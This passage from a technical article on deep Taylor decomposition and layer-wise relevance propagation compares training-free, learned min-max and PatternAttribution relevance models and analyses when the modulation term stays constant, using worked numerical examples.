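Different explanations of the same function can also conserve relevance equally well. For the maximum of 3 and 1, for example, three different pairs of input relevances all add up to 3. The ReLU network above gives 2.5 and 0.5. For a max-pooling neuron, which computes the same maximum, the constant pooling ratio gives 2.25 and 0.75, and winner-take-all gives 3 and 0.

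In the journal version, Montavon and colleagues list the training-free model as conservative and the learned min-max model as conservative only up to a fitting error. The learned model predicts $R_k$ and can be wrong, whereas the training-free model's constant is set to match a given $R_k$, so this difference does not make the training-free model more accurate.

Constancy matters for a different claim, that the shares are the first-order Taylor terms of the actual relevance function. If the modulation terms vary too much, the z+ rule still conserves relevance, keeps it positive and takes little compute, but it loses the theoretical justification that deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to provide. Sixt and Landgraf accept that an explanation method may need simplifications, but they ask for these simplifications, and any violations of them, to be made transparent. A conservation check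 cannot reveal such a violation. Detecting one requires changing the activations, recomputing the relevance and comparing the result with the relevance model.

### What the original version requires

The derivation requires every hidden layer to use the z+ rule, because the next step down needs relevance in the form $a_j c_j$, an activation times a positive factor. Only the first layer, where relevance reaches the pixels, can use another rule, such as the w-squared or box-constrained rule. The w-squared rule ignores the activations and can give relevance to an inactive neuron, for which $a_j c_j$ is always zero. The box-constrained rule has the same problem whenever its additional terms are not zero. The plain z rule produces a factor $a_j$, but the other factor can be negative.

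In their tutorial, Montavon and colleagues are less strict in practice. They suggest LRP-alpha2-beta1 for the hidden layers if a heatmap is too diffuse or needs negative relevance. This rule distributes twice the neuron's relevance among its excitatory inputs and subtracts the surplus from its inhibitory ones. It had worked well on CaffeNet, while the z+ rule was more stable on the deeper GoogleNet. These recommendations are empirical, because LRP-alpha2-beta1 can make the modulation term negative, in which case the relevance-neuron derivation no longer applies.

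The networks also have to meet conditions that CaffeNet and GoogleNet did not. Both had positive biases. In the preprint's version, these absorb some of the relevance. The four-step program in the tutorial sets all biases to zero in its copy of the layer, so they absorb none. For example, a neuron with weights 2 and 1, a bias of 1, and inputs 3 and 0 has an activation of 7. If its relevance is also 7, the preprint's version gives 6 to the first input and 1 to the bias, while the program gives all 7 to the first input.

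Neither result comes from a Taylor expansion at a root, because this neuron has no admissible root. The preprint's version at least matches the effect of setting the first input to zero, which lowers the activation by 6. The program conserves relevance but attributes the effect of the bias to the input. It also divides by zero when only the bias keeps a neuron active, because $z_k$ is then zero. The tutorial suggests adding a small stabilising term in such cases, which prevents the division by zero but loses the neuron's relevance. None of these problems would arise if the biases were zero or negative.

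Normalization layers, which rescale each activation according to the activity of other neurons, were another obstacle. Montavon and colleagues bypassed them when propagating relevance downward, so each neuron kept the relevance of its normalized activation and the total was preserved. But the modulation term in the product form must then also include the rescaling factor, which depends on the other neurons' activations. The preprint gives no argument for treating this factor as constant. The tutorial mentions a more sophisticated rule by Binder and colleagues, who applied a local Taylor expansion to the normalization function. Their explanations were somewhat more selective, meaning that the features with the most relevance had more effect on the score.

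### The modulated ReLU

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Montavon, Binder and colleagues, 2019), an overview chapter, again presents LRP as a deep Taylor decomposition, but it also discusses how to choose the rule for each layer separately. This calls for a more flexible relevance model. In *Layer wise relevance propagation*, a set of online notes based on the chapter, the substitute for the relevance function is a "modulated ReLU activation", which we can write as

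$$\hat{R}_k(a) = c_k \cdot \max\Big(0, \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

with $c_k$ set so that $\hat{R}_k$ equals the true relevance $R_k$ at the actual activations. As with a single ReLU neuron, a Taylor expansion of this function is exact at any reference point on the active side.

The formula is almost the same as the relevance neuron's. In 2015, the product form followed from using the z+ rule in the layer above, whereas here we substitute it for the relevance function as a model and set $c_k$ so that the two agree at the data point. Because $c_k$ now stays outside the maximum, it can also be negative. We choose the reference point separately, so one hidden layer can use the plain z rule and another the z+ rule.

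The relevance must still be zero whenever the neuron is inactive, because otherwise no value of $c_k$ could make the model match. The w-squared and box-constrained rules therefore cannot be used in the hidden layers. For an active neuron, setting $c_k = R_k / a_k$ always makes the model match, however the true relevance behaves at other activations.

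## The learned min-max relevance model and how it compared

The training-free model reuses the network's weights and assumes that the higher layers contribute only a constant factor. Montavon and colleagues also proposed the min-max model, which has its own weights, fitted to relevance scores computed for many inputs. They tested it on one small network.

### A bias driven from above

Suppose that $k$ is a pooling neuron and that we already know its relevance $R_k$, as well as the relevances $R_l$ of the detection neurons in the layer above it. The min-max model predicts $R_k$ from the activations $a_i$ below:

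$$y_j = \max\Big(0, \sum_i a_i v_{ij} + h_j\Big), \qquad \hat{R}_k = \sum_j y_j$$

$$h_j = \min\Big(0, \sum_l R_l v_{lj} + d_j\Big)$$

This is a detection-pooling network with new weights $v_{ij}$. Its units $y_j$ replace the network's own detection neurons, so relevance passes from $k$ to these units and then to the inputs. The bias $h_j$ depends on the higher-layer relevances through a second set of weights, $v_{lj}$, and a constant, $d_j$. The minimum keeps $h_j$ from being positive. (This bias is unrelated to the upper pixel limit $h_i$ in the box-constrained rule.)

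Montavon and colleagues wanted the bias to act as an inhibitor. For example, a detector for curved strokes responds to both a 3 and a 5. If the network is meant to detect digits from 0 to 3, only the higher layers can determine that the strokes matter in the 3 but not in the 5. When no relevant higher-level feature matches what a unit detects, $h_j$ should be strongly negative and switch the unit off. Montavon and colleagues considered such top-down information necessary for the local parts of a heatmap to fit together.

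Take a unit whose weighted sum from below is 3, with one higher neuron, $v_{lj} = 1$ and $d_j = -5$:

| Higher relevance $R_l$ | Bias $h_j$ | Output $y_j$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 4 | −1 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 |

Higher relevance can remove the inhibition, but it can't raise the unit's output above what the lower-layer activations support. Once $R_l$ reaches 5, the output stays at 3.

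Under the z+ rule, if we hold the activations fixed and double every $R_l$, then $R_k$ doubles too. The training-free model reproduces this because the higher layers enter it as a factor. The min-max model does not, because they enter it as a bias with a ceiling. This mismatch may do little harm when the total relevance is about the same for every image that contains the object, but it could matter more for a classifier whose scores vary widely.

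### Fitting and propagation

We fit the weights $v_{ij}$ and $v_{lj}$ and the constants $d_j$ by minimising the mean squared error over the data,

$$\min \big\langle (\hat{R}_k - R_k)^2 \big\rangle$$

where $R_k$ is the relevance that the rule in the layer above assigns to neuron $k$. In a deeper network, the layers would need fitting from the top down, since each layer's targets come from the propagation above it.

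Propagation through the min-max model follows the one-layer case. Each unit receives its own output as relevance, $R_j = y_j$, and passes it down using one of the usual rules, with $v_{ij}$ in place of $w_{ij}$. The 2015 preprint's section on the min-max model has a misprint in the box-constrained rule, but the supplement has the correct form.

Neuron $k$ passes down the prediction $\hat{R}_k$, which may differ from $R_k$. If $R_k$ is 10 and the model predicts 9, one unit of relevance is lost. Multiplying each share by $R_k / \hat{R}_k$ would restore exact conservation whenever the prediction is above zero, but it would not make the shares more accurate relative to each other.

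The fitted model also doesn't remove the need to treat the higher layers as constant. Montavon and colleagues justify using the one-layer rules by arguing that $h_j$ is never positive and depends only weakly on the activations $a_i$, but the relevances $R_l$ inside $h_j$ depend on those activations through the forward pass.

In the example with $R_l = 4$, the unit's output is 2. The min-max model holds the bias constant, here at −1, so the unit reaches zero when the weighted sum falls from 3 to 1. If $R_l$ instead fell in proportion to the sum, the bias would become more negative and the unit would reach zero at a sum of about 2.14. The two root points can divide the relevance differently if the unit has several inputs. The training-free model holds a factor constant instead of a bias.

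### The tests on handwritten digits

The first experiment of the 2015 paper needed no relevance model. It used the one-layer network described earlier, which detects a digit from 0 to 3 with a distractor from 4 to 9 beside it. The images measured 28 by 56 pixels, with values from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white. Montavon and colleagues kept the biases at or below zero throughout training and chose numerical targets so that all positive examples would have roughly the same amount of relevance to distribute.

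Every method put most of the relevance on the correct digit. Sensitivity analysis, which scores pixels by their squared derivatives, also put a considerable amount on the empty border of the image. The w-squared rule gave blurred heatmaps that did not line up perfectly with the strokes. The box-constrained rule also gave blurred heatmaps, but they were complete and well aligned. Both rules conserved the score and gave no negative relevance, as the theory requires.

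The second experiment added a layer. The 400 detection neurons at the bottom fed 100 pooling neurons, each summing a group of four. Another 400 detection neurons read these 100 values, and a single output neuron added up their activations. Montavon and colleagues applied the z+ rule in the top layer to get the relevances of the 100 pooling neurons. They then fitted a min-max model to these relevances, with the pixels as input. The network and the min-max model each took 300,000 steps of stochastic gradient descent, with 20 examples per step. Both relevance models used the box-constrained rule for the final propagation to the pixels.

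Both models produced complete heatmaps, similar to those from the one-layer network, and Montavon and colleagues judged the two models' heatmaps similar in quality. They plotted the total relevance of the pixels against the network's score for many images. The training-free model conserved the score exactly, and the min-max model nearly conserved it. Neither model gave any pixel negative relevance.

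The supplement compares deep Taylor decomposition with the older LRP rules on both networks, using the min-max model for the deeper one. Deep Taylor heatmaps looked much the same in every setting, whereas the best LRP parameters varied between settings. LRP-alpha2-beta1, for instance, produced a lot of negative relevance on the digits. But the LRP heatmaps were sharper and tended to put very little relevance on irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues acknowledged this advantage and left explaining it to future work.

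### CaffeNet and GoogleNet

For the large image classifiers, Montavon and colleagues used only the training-free relevance model. They took photographs from Pixabay and Wikimedia Commons and applied the box-constrained rule in the first convolutional layer and the z+ rule in all the others.

The published examples are eight photographs and a separate study of a volcano. The heatmaps marked a shark's dorsal fin, a cat's head, the flame above some matchsticks and the wheels of a motorcycle. They covered both frogs in another photograph and mostly ignored distracting structure such as the grass behind the motorcycle. They worked less well on two photographs, one of overlapping sheep against a background of the same colour and one of a scooter in a busy street. In both, they assigned a significant amount of relevance to the background. In the volcano image, relevance lay along both sides of the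 volcano's outline. A close-up showed a grid pattern caused by the spacing of the first layer's filters, which was 4 pixels in CaffeNet and 2 in GoogleNet.

The two networks gave very similar heatmaps, which Montavon and colleagues counted in the method's favour because it seemed to work regardless of architecture. They also found GoogleNet's heatmaps better and connected this with its higher accuracy. However, the heatmaps could also be similar because they depend mostly on the image and the early layers. These demonstrations don't show which explanation is right, and none of them involves the min-max model.

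### How much the comparison can tell

The digit test was easy for both models. The top part of the two-layer network is a one-layer detection-pooling network, for which the relevance function is known, so only the step from the pooling neurons to the pixels needed a relevance model. The pooling was also a plain sum, so the pooling ratio was exactly 1. The training-free model therefore approximated only the top-down term, and only once. The network had a single output neuron, so the min-max model did not have to predict relevances for several competing classes.

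The measurements of conservation and positivity could not have shown the min-max model to be better either. The training-free model satisfies both properties by construction, because its constant cancels, so the min-max model can at best match it. Montavon and colleagues judged the quality of the heatmaps by eye. They did not measure how far the score fell when the most relevant pixels were deleted, which could have distinguished two heatmaps that both satisfy conservation and positivity.

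Even a perfect fit would not show that the model assigns relevance to the right inputs. Squared error compares the values of $\hat{R}_k$ and $R_k$, but a Taylor expansion uses the slope with respect to each input. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value in the data, and the true relevance is their sum. Models with weights 1 and 1 or 2 and 0 both fit perfectly. If both pixels have the value 3, the z+ rule gives them relevances of 3 and 3 under the first set of weights, and 6 and 0 under the second.

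The two models agree wherever there are data and differ only when one pixel changes without the other, which is the change a partial derivative measures. Neighbouring pixels in real images often have similar, though not identical, values, so the data may determine the individual slopes poorly. The training-free model avoids this ambiguity because it takes its weights from the network. Whether those weights are right for the relevance function depends on how constant the modulation term is.

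The regression target limits the comparison too. Montavon and colleagues call $R_k$ the true relevance, but it is the output of the z+ rule in the layer above, and a different rule there would have given the model different targets to fit. A good fit therefore shows that the min-max model can reproduce the z+ rule's result, but it is not independent evidence for that result. The target is also only one number for each pooling neuron, so it doesn't specify how the relevance should divide among the units $y_j$, and this division is a by-product of the fit.

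The similarity of the heatmaps is still mildly encouraging for the training-free model. The min-max model could learn other weights and suppress units depending on the higher layers, yet its heatmaps looked about the same. Treating the top-down term as a constant therefore seems to have done little visible damage on this task. The evidence is weak, because both methods used the same rules above and below.

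### What the training buys

In principle, the min-max model can use top-down information more finely than the training-free model. The training-free model has a single top-down term for each pooling neuron, so every detection neuron in the pool receives relevance in proportion to its activation. Each unit of the min-max model has its own bias, and higher-level relevance can switch off one unit while its neighbour stays active. This could matter if a pool contains detectors for several kinds of stroke.

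The min-max model requires a second training run, which in the digit experiment took as many steps as training the network itself. CaffeNet and GoogleNet would have needed fitted models for neurons in many layers, and fitting errors could build up as relevance is passed down through them. Fitting also requires suitable data, which someone who downloads a trained network may not have, and the model would have to be refitted if the network's weights changed.

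Training the relevance model is also a nonconvex problem in general, as Montavon and colleagues note, so two runs can end with different weights and hence different heatmaps for the same prediction. A user would not know whether a feature of the heatmap came from the network or from the run. The digit test showed no gain in quality to offset these drawbacks. The test was too easy to rule out a gain on harder tasks, but it gave little reason to train a relevance model.

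Later presentations from the same group use the training-free form. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) builds its relevance neuron from the network's weights, as the 2017 tutorial does. The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) still uses the term "relevance model" for a tractable local approximation and adds that the choice of model depends on the method used to compute $R_k$. Sixt and Landgraf criticize the recursive decomposition in general on theoretical grounds, but they also use the training-free model in their experiments.

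### PatternAttribution

Another way to bring data into deep Taylor decomposition is to learn the search direction. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) proposed PatternAttribution, which does this for every neuron.

They start from a linear model. Suppose that the data have two components, a signal that varies with the quantity $y$ we want to predict and a distractor that doesn't:

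$$x = y \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \epsilon \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The weights $(1, -1)$ recover $y$ exactly because they cancel the distractor. The second input has a weight of −1 although it contains no signal. If the distractor's direction changes, the weights have to change too, even when the signal stays the same. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that we can't use the weights alone to identify which part of the input carries the signal, and that we have to learn this from data.

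A variation on their example shows how this affects the z+ rule. Let the distractor point along $(1, -1)$, so that the right weights are $(1, 1)$. With $y = 3$ and $\epsilon = -2$, the inputs are 1 and 2, and the output is 3. The z+ rule assigns the inputs relevances of 1 and 2. Redistributing the output along the signal direction, $(1, 0)$, would assign 3 to the first input and 0 to the second.

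In deep Taylor decomposition, the root point is an estimate of the distractor, and the data point minus the root point is an estimate of the signal. We can therefore use a learned direction $p_j$, which Kindermans and colleagues call a pattern, as the search direction in the general propagation rule.

Almost any direction gives a valid rule, so the method needs a criterion for choosing among them. Kindermans and colleagues subtract the estimated signal from the input and ask how well the best linear readout of the remainder can still predict the neuron's output. A good estimate leaves nothing to predict. For a linear neuron with output $y_j$, the solution is

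$$p_j = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y_j]}{\mathrm{var}[y_j]}$$

A ReLU blocks negative values, so the weights have to cancel distractors only in inputs that activate the neuron. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate separate patterns for positive and negative values of the weighted sum and use the positive one for attribution.

The tests used VGG-16, a large image classifier, with half of the ImageNet training images for estimating the patterns and 50,000 validation images for evaluation. Estimating the patterns took three to four hours on four GPUs, compared with several days for training the network. Outside the first layer, directions taken from the weights captured the signal little better than random ones. The learned patterns did much better in every layer, although the dense layers needed separate patterns for positive and negative values.

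A second test replaced image patches of 9 by 9 pixels with their average colour, starting with the most relevant, and tracked the classifier's confidence. Confidence fell fastest, by a large margin, with the two-pattern version. The version with a single linear pattern did poorly, despite its good results on individual convolutional neurons. The alternatives corresponded to the plain z and w-squared rules, so the test didn't compare PatternAttribution with the z+ rule, the usual choice for the training-free model.

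PatternAttribution is easier to fit than the min-max model because its target is the neuron's own output, which we know exactly, and each pattern has a closed-form solution. One set of patterns serves every class. But PatternAttribution doesn't model the relevance function. It takes the relevance from the layer above as given, and the patterns only determine how to divide it.

| | Training-free | Min-max | PatternAttribution |
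|---|---|---|---|
| What is learned | nothing | weights and top-down bias | a direction for each neuron |
| Fitted to | – | relevance scores | inputs and neuron outputs |
| Amount passed down | $R_k$ | prediction $\hat{R}_k$ | $R_k$ |
| Higher layers affect the division among inputs | no | yes, through $h_j$ | no |
| Networks in the original tests | digit networks, CaffeNet, GoogleNet | two-layer digit network | VGG-16 |

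In the variation above, setting the second input to zero would lower the output from 3 to 1, yet PatternAttribution gives that input no relevance. This makes sense if we want to know where the signal lies in the data, but it is misleading if we want to know which inputs the network's output depends on.

Learning the directions did not keep the explanation sensitive to the higher layers, either. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, replaced the parameters of VGG-16 with random values, starting from the last layer. Randomising that layer changed the prediction, but the PatternAttribution heatmap only switched its sign. Sixt and colleagues attribute this to the matrices that carry relevance from layer to layer. In PatternAttribution, one direction dominates these matrices much more than it dominates the original weights, so different relevances at the last layer tend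 towards the same pattern at the input. They proved that this must happen for the z+ rule, but could not prove it for PatternAttribution and relied on measurements instead. They did not test the min-max model, whose top-down bias might have helped.

PatternAttribution found some users. *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019) shows how to implement it in iNNvestigate, a library for explanation methods. *Evaluation of Interpretability for Deep Learning algorithms in EEG Emotion Recognition* (2021) applies it to brain recordings in a case study on autism.

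### Later learned rules

Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Propagation Rules for Attribution Map Generation*, went further and made the backward pass trainable. At the nonlinear layers, they inserted a small module that multiplies the incoming gradient by learned parameters and passes the result through a squashing function. The heatmap is the gradient that reaches the image, multiplied by the image.

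Yang and colleagues train the module by masking pixels. Deleting high-scoring pixels should lower the class prediction and deleting low-scoring ones should raise it, while a penalty discourages deleting too much. They train the module anew for every image, which takes about three seconds with VGG-16. They report state-of-the-art results, but part of their evaluation also masks pixels and measures the change in output, which is close to what the module was trained to optimise.

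This approach doesn't fit a relevance function or need a root point, and it has no term to enforce conservation. But its objective, unlike the min-max model's, depends on how the network actually behaves when the input changes.

A limited literature search found no later method that fits a model to relevance scores by regression, as the min-max model does, so the idea does not appear to have been widely adopted. Recent overviews describe fixed rules instead. *Playing the network backward* (2026) presents them as variants of one backward recursion that differ in how they weight each input's contribution, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the practice of using different rules in different layers.

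People now largely choose the adjustment that the min-max model left to regression. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) found that one LRP configuration outperformed all the other attribution methods tested, but that performance depended on the rules and their parameters. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) therefore asks users to justify the rule they choose for each layer.

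## When the modulation term is constant and when it is not

The propagation rules work whether or not the modulation term is constant, but the claim that they are Taylor expansions depends on the term being constant. Montavon and colleagues gave a verbal argument that it is constant but did not estimate how much it varies. Here we work out the size of the effect from the definitions.

### The term that the model drops

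The relevance of neuron $j$ has the form $R_j = a_j c_j$, and the next step down needs its slope with respect to each activation $a_i$ in the layer below. By the product rule, this slope has two terms:

$$\frac{\partial R_j}{\partial a_i} = c_j \frac{\partial a_j}{\partial a_i} + a_j \frac{\partial c_j}{\partial a_i}$$

The training-free model keeps the first term, which is $c_j w_{ij}$ for an active neuron, and drops the second. The dropped term is itself a sum, because $a_i$ usually feeds many neurons in $j$'s layer and all of them can affect $c_j$:

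$$\frac{\partial c_j}{\partial a_i} = \sum_{j'} \frac{\partial c_j}{\partial a_{j'}} \frac{\partial a_{j'}}{\partial a_i}$$

The neuron's own activation contributes only one term to this sum, the one with $j' = j$, and the dilution argument applies only to that term.

Sixt and Landgraf apply the product rule to the exact recursion and get an extra term that contains the derivative of the root point. This term expresses the same effect, since the modulation term changes when the root used in the layer above moves.

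### Two neurons and a subtraction

If a layer has activations $a = (2, 1)$ and the one neuron above it has weights 1 and −1 and no bias, that neuron's activation is $2 - 1 = 1$. We set its relevance equal to its activation. The z+ rule assigns all of this relevance to the first lower-layer neuron, the only one with a positive weight, so $R_1 = 1$ and $c_1 = R_1 / a_1 = 0.5$.

We can write the true relevance function down exactly. As long as $a_1$ is larger than $a_2$,

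$$R_1 = a_1 - a_2, \qquad c_1 = \frac{a_1 - a_2}{a_1}$$

The relevance model replaces $R_1$ with $0.5\,a_1$. The two agree at the data point, but if we raise $a_2$ from 1 to 2, the true relevance falls to 0 while the model still gives 1. The model's slopes with respect to $a_1$ and $a_2$ are also wrong, at 0.5 and 0 instead of 1 and −1.

$R_1$ is exactly linear in the activations of its layer, but it doesn't fit the model, which requires $R_1$ to be a constant multiple of $a_1$ alone.

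The error affects the explanation once there is another layer below. Suppose two non-negative inputs feed these neurons, with $a_1 = x_1 + x_2$ and $a_2 = x_2$. At $x = (1, 1)$, the activations are 2 and 1. The output is $(x_1 + x_2) - x_2 = x_1$, so the second input has no effect on it. The true relevance function of the first neuron is also $x_1$, and a Taylor expansion at its root, $x_1 = 0$, gives the inputs relevances of 1 and 0.

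The training-free model decomposes $0.5\,(x_1 + x_2)$ instead and gives each input 0.5. The dropped term accounts for the whole difference. For $x_2$, the kept term is 0.5 and the dropped term is −0.5, because raising $x_2$ raises both activations and lowers $c_1$. The explanation is still conservative and positive, but half of the relevance goes to an input that does not affect the output.

### Positive weights and zero biases

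The modulation term is exactly constant if all the weights above layer $j$ are positive or zero and all the biases there are zero. No upper neuron then has anything to subtract, so $a_k$ equals the denominator $\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+$. The two cancel in the recursion for $c_j$, which leaves

$$c_j = \sum_k w_{jk} c_k$$

This starts from 1 at the output and contains only weights, so it holds for every input. Layer $j$ itself can have weights of either sign and negative biases. The one-layer detection-pooling network meets the condition, and so does the small network that computes the larger of two numbers, whose output neuron has three weights of one half.

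Sixt and Landgraf argue that the modulation term cannot be globally constant, because a different input can produce a totally different output and hence a different amount of relevance. This is too strong as a general claim, because the relevance can also change through $a_j$, and here it changes only through $a_j$.

This exception is not much help in practice, however. ReLU neurons with positive weights, zero biases and non-negative inputs never switch off, so everything above layer $j$ is a linear function of $a_j$. We could replace those layers with a single weighted sum, so they add no depth to the network beyond what the layers up to $j$ provide.

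Even when the weights are positive, a negative bias prevents the modulation term from being exactly constant. If $b_k$ is negative, the recursion multiplies each contribution by $1 - |b_k| / \sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}$, which changes with the activations. A zero or negative bias guarantees a root on the z+ segment, but only a zero bias keeps the modulation term constant.

*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) rewrites a network so that its weights are non-negative. It splits each layer into a positive and a negative stream, treats the streams as two sets of neurons, and propagates relevance through both. This removes the difference between LRP-0 and the z+ rule, since no negative weights remain for the z+ rule to ignore. But the rewritten network computes the same function as the original. If that function is nonlinear, some nonlinearity must remain in the rewritten layers, and non-negative weights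 alone don't make the modulation terms constant.

### LRP-0 and the gradient

LRP-0 allows weights of both signs. Its denominator is the full weighted sum, $\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}$, which equals $a_k$ for an active neuron without a bias. The cancellation therefore works again, and

$$c_j = \sum_{k \text{ active}} w_{jk} c_k$$

This is the recursion that backpropagation uses to compute gradients, so $c_j$ is the slope of the output with respect to $a_j$. It stays constant throughout a linear region because the same neurons above it stay active.

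In the two-neuron example, the modulation terms are 1 and −1 and the relevances are 2 and −1. The first neuron passes a relevance of 1 to each of the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the second passes −1 to $x_2$. The totals are 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$, which is correct because the output equals $x_1$.

The second modulation term is negative, so the relevance model must be the modulated ReLU. *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification* (2021) derives LRP-0 from this kind of relevance model by placing the reference point at zero. Without biases, this expansion is exact in the limit, for the same reason that gradient times input is.

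LRP-0 also loses this property when there are biases. The neuron in the earlier example had weights 2 and −1, a bias of −1, and inputs 3 and 1. Its weighted sum before the bias is 5 and its activation is 4, so the modulation terms are 1.6 and −0.8, which are 4/5 of the slopes 2 and −1. If the first input rises to 6, the fraction becomes 10/11, although the neuron stays in the same linear region.

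In a network without biases, LRP-0 therefore satisfies the assumption behind the relevance model, but it computes gradient times input. Deep Taylor decomposition was meant to improve on gradient times input, partly because the gradients are noisy. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* illustrates this noise by applying VGG-16 to consecutive video frames of an athlete lifting a barbell. The gradient of the "barbell" score changed much faster than the score itself.

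Under the z+ rule, the modulation term can change within a linear region. The activations $(2, 1)$ and $(2, 1.5)$ lie in the same region, with slopes of 1 and −1 at both, yet the modulation term falls from 0.5 to 0.25 between them. Sixt and Landgraf suggest that a locally constant modulation term could be correct if the root point stays in the same linear region as the data point. That condition is enough for LRP-0 without biases, but not for the z+ rule.

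### The gamma rule in between

The gamma rule, which Montavon, Binder and colleagues introduced in their 2019 overview chapter, *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, lies between the two. It strengthens the positive weights by a chosen factor without discarding the negative ones:

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{a_j (w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^+)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} (w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^+)} R_k, \qquad \gamma \ge 0$$

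With $\gamma = 0$ this is LRP-0, and as $\gamma$ grows it approaches the z+ rule. The corresponding search path lowers all the activations, but lowers those with positive weights faster. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020), which explains how similar a network considers two inputs, writes it as

$$\tilde{a}_j = a_j - t\, a_j \big(1 + \gamma \cdot 1_{w_{jk} > 0}\big)$$

where the indicator $1_{w_{jk} > 0}$ is 1 for a positive weight and 0 otherwise.

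For the two-neuron example at $\gamma = 1$, the modified weights are 2 and −1, and the denominator is $4 - 1 = 3$. The first neuron receives $4/3$ and the second $-1/3$, so the modulation terms are $2/3$ and $-1/3$. We can compare the three rules by building the model at $(2, 1)$ and then raising $a_2$ to 1.5:

| | LRP-0 | Gamma rule, $\gamma = 1$ | z+ rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modulation terms at $(2, 1)$ | 1, −1 | 2/3, −1/3 | 1/2, 0 |
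| Relevances at $(2, 1)$ | 2, −1 | 4/3, −1/3 | 1, 0 |
| Root point in this layer | (0, 0) | (2/3, 2/3) | (1, 1) |
| True $R_1$ at $(2, 1.5)$ | 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Model's $R_1$ at $(2, 1.5)$ | 2 | 1.33 | 1 |

The "true" relevance differs between the columns because each rule defines its own relevance function. The model is exact for LRP-0, too high by two thirds for the gamma rule, and too high by a factor of two for the z+ rule. Increasing $\gamma$ removes negative relevance from the explanation but makes the assumption that the modulation term is constant less accurate.

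All three models match the true relevance at $(2, 1)$, but only LRP-0 also gets the slopes right.

### How much one activation matters

The two-neuron example has no dilution, since each activation is a large part of its layer. To see what happens in a wide layer, take an upper neuron $k$ and divide its weighted sum into excitation $P$ and inhibition $N$:

$$P = \sum_j a_j w_{jk}^+, \qquad N = \sum_j a_j |w_{jk}^-| + |b_k|, \qquad a_k = P - N$$

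The bias is zero or negative, so it counts as inhibition. Under the z+ rule, a neuron $j$ with a positive weight to $k$ has the modulation term

$$c_j = w_{jk}\, c_k\, \frac{P - N}{P}$$

if $k$ is the only neuron above it. Holding $c_k$ fixed and differentiating gives the relative sensitivity of $c_j$ to $a_j$, which is the percentage change in $c_j$ for a one per cent change in $a_j$:

$$\frac{a_j}{c_j} \frac{\partial c_j}{\partial a_j} = \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{P} \cdot \frac{N}{P - N}$$

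When only $a_j$ changes, this number is also the size of the dropped term relative to the kept term. In the two-neuron example it is $1 \times 1 = 1$, so the two terms are equal and the true slope is twice the model's.

The fraction $a_j w_{jk} / P$ is the neuron's share of the excitation. It is small in a wide layer, which is the dilution that Montavon and colleagues had in mind. The other fraction, $N / (P - N)$, can offset this dilution because it is large when inhibition almost cancels excitation. A small relative change in $P$ is then a large relative change in $P - N$.

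With 100 equal excitatory inputs and an inhibition of 90% of the excitation, the sensitivity is $0.01 \times 9 = 0.09$. The model's slope with respect to the neuron's own activation is then about 8% too low, which supports the dilution argument as far as it goes. The result depends strongly on the balance between excitation and inhibition:

| $N/P$ | Sensitivity to one of 100 equal inputs | Sensitivity to all 100 together |
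|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 99 |

A ratio of 0.9 is not extreme. Suppose that a neuron has 200 inputs, all with activation 1, and that each weight is 1 or −1 at random. The weighted sum then has a standard deviation of about 14, and it averages about 11 when the neuron is active. An active neuron therefore receives, on average, about 106 units of excitation and 94 of inhibition, a ratio of 0.89. Training changes the weights, so a real network may be more or less balanced, but we should expect large cancellations unless we have a reason not to.

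In the same calculation with 20,000 random inputs instead of 200, excitation and inhibition are each about 10,000, and a typical active neuron has an activation of about 113. The sensitivity to one excitatory input falls from about 0.08 to about 0.009. This is only a factor of nine for a layer a hundred times as wide, because excitation and inhibition cancel more closely as each input's share shrinks.

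Montavon and colleagues also relied on the outer sum, over the neurons in the layer above, to keep $c_j$ approximately constant, but its effect is weaker than they suggest. If $j$ feeds several upper neurons, the relative sensitivity of $c_j$ is the average of the individual sensitivities, weighted by how much each upper neuron contributes to $c_j$. None of these sensitivities is negative, so they can't cancel, and the average of ten sensitivities of 0.09 is still 0.09.

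The weighting does help in one respect, because a barely active upper neuron has a high sensitivity but contributes little to $c_j$. For example, suppose $j$ feeds two upper neurons with equal $w_{jk} c_k$ and 100 equal excitatory inputs each, one with $N/P = 0.9$ and the other with no inhibition. Their contributions to $c_j$ are in the ratio 0.1 to 1, and the overall sensitivity is only about 0.008. Treating $c_j$ as constant is therefore a better approximation when the relevance of $j$ comes mostly from strongly active neurons above it.

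All these figures hold $c_k$ fixed. In a deeper network $c_k$ also varies, and its relative changes add to those calculated here.

### Many activations at once

A sensitivity of 0.09 would be harmless if only one activation changed, since a 10% fall in that activation lowers $c_j$ by about 0.9%. But when all 100 excitatory activations change together, the sensitivity is 9 (last column of the table). If they all fall by 5% and the inhibition stays the same, $c_j$ falls by 47%. If they all fall by 10% instead, neuron $k$ switches off and $c_j$ drops to zero.

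Widening the layer makes this worse. In the calculation with random weights, the joint sensitivity rises from about 8 with 200 inputs to about 88 with 20,000. Dilution makes $c_j$ less dependent on each individual activation, but $c_j$ still depends strongly on changes the activations share.

The z+ search for a root of $R_j$ lowers many activations $a_i$ together. These activations also feed other neurons in $j$'s layer, so many of those neurons change too. How much $c_j$ changes depends on whether excitation and inhibition fall together.

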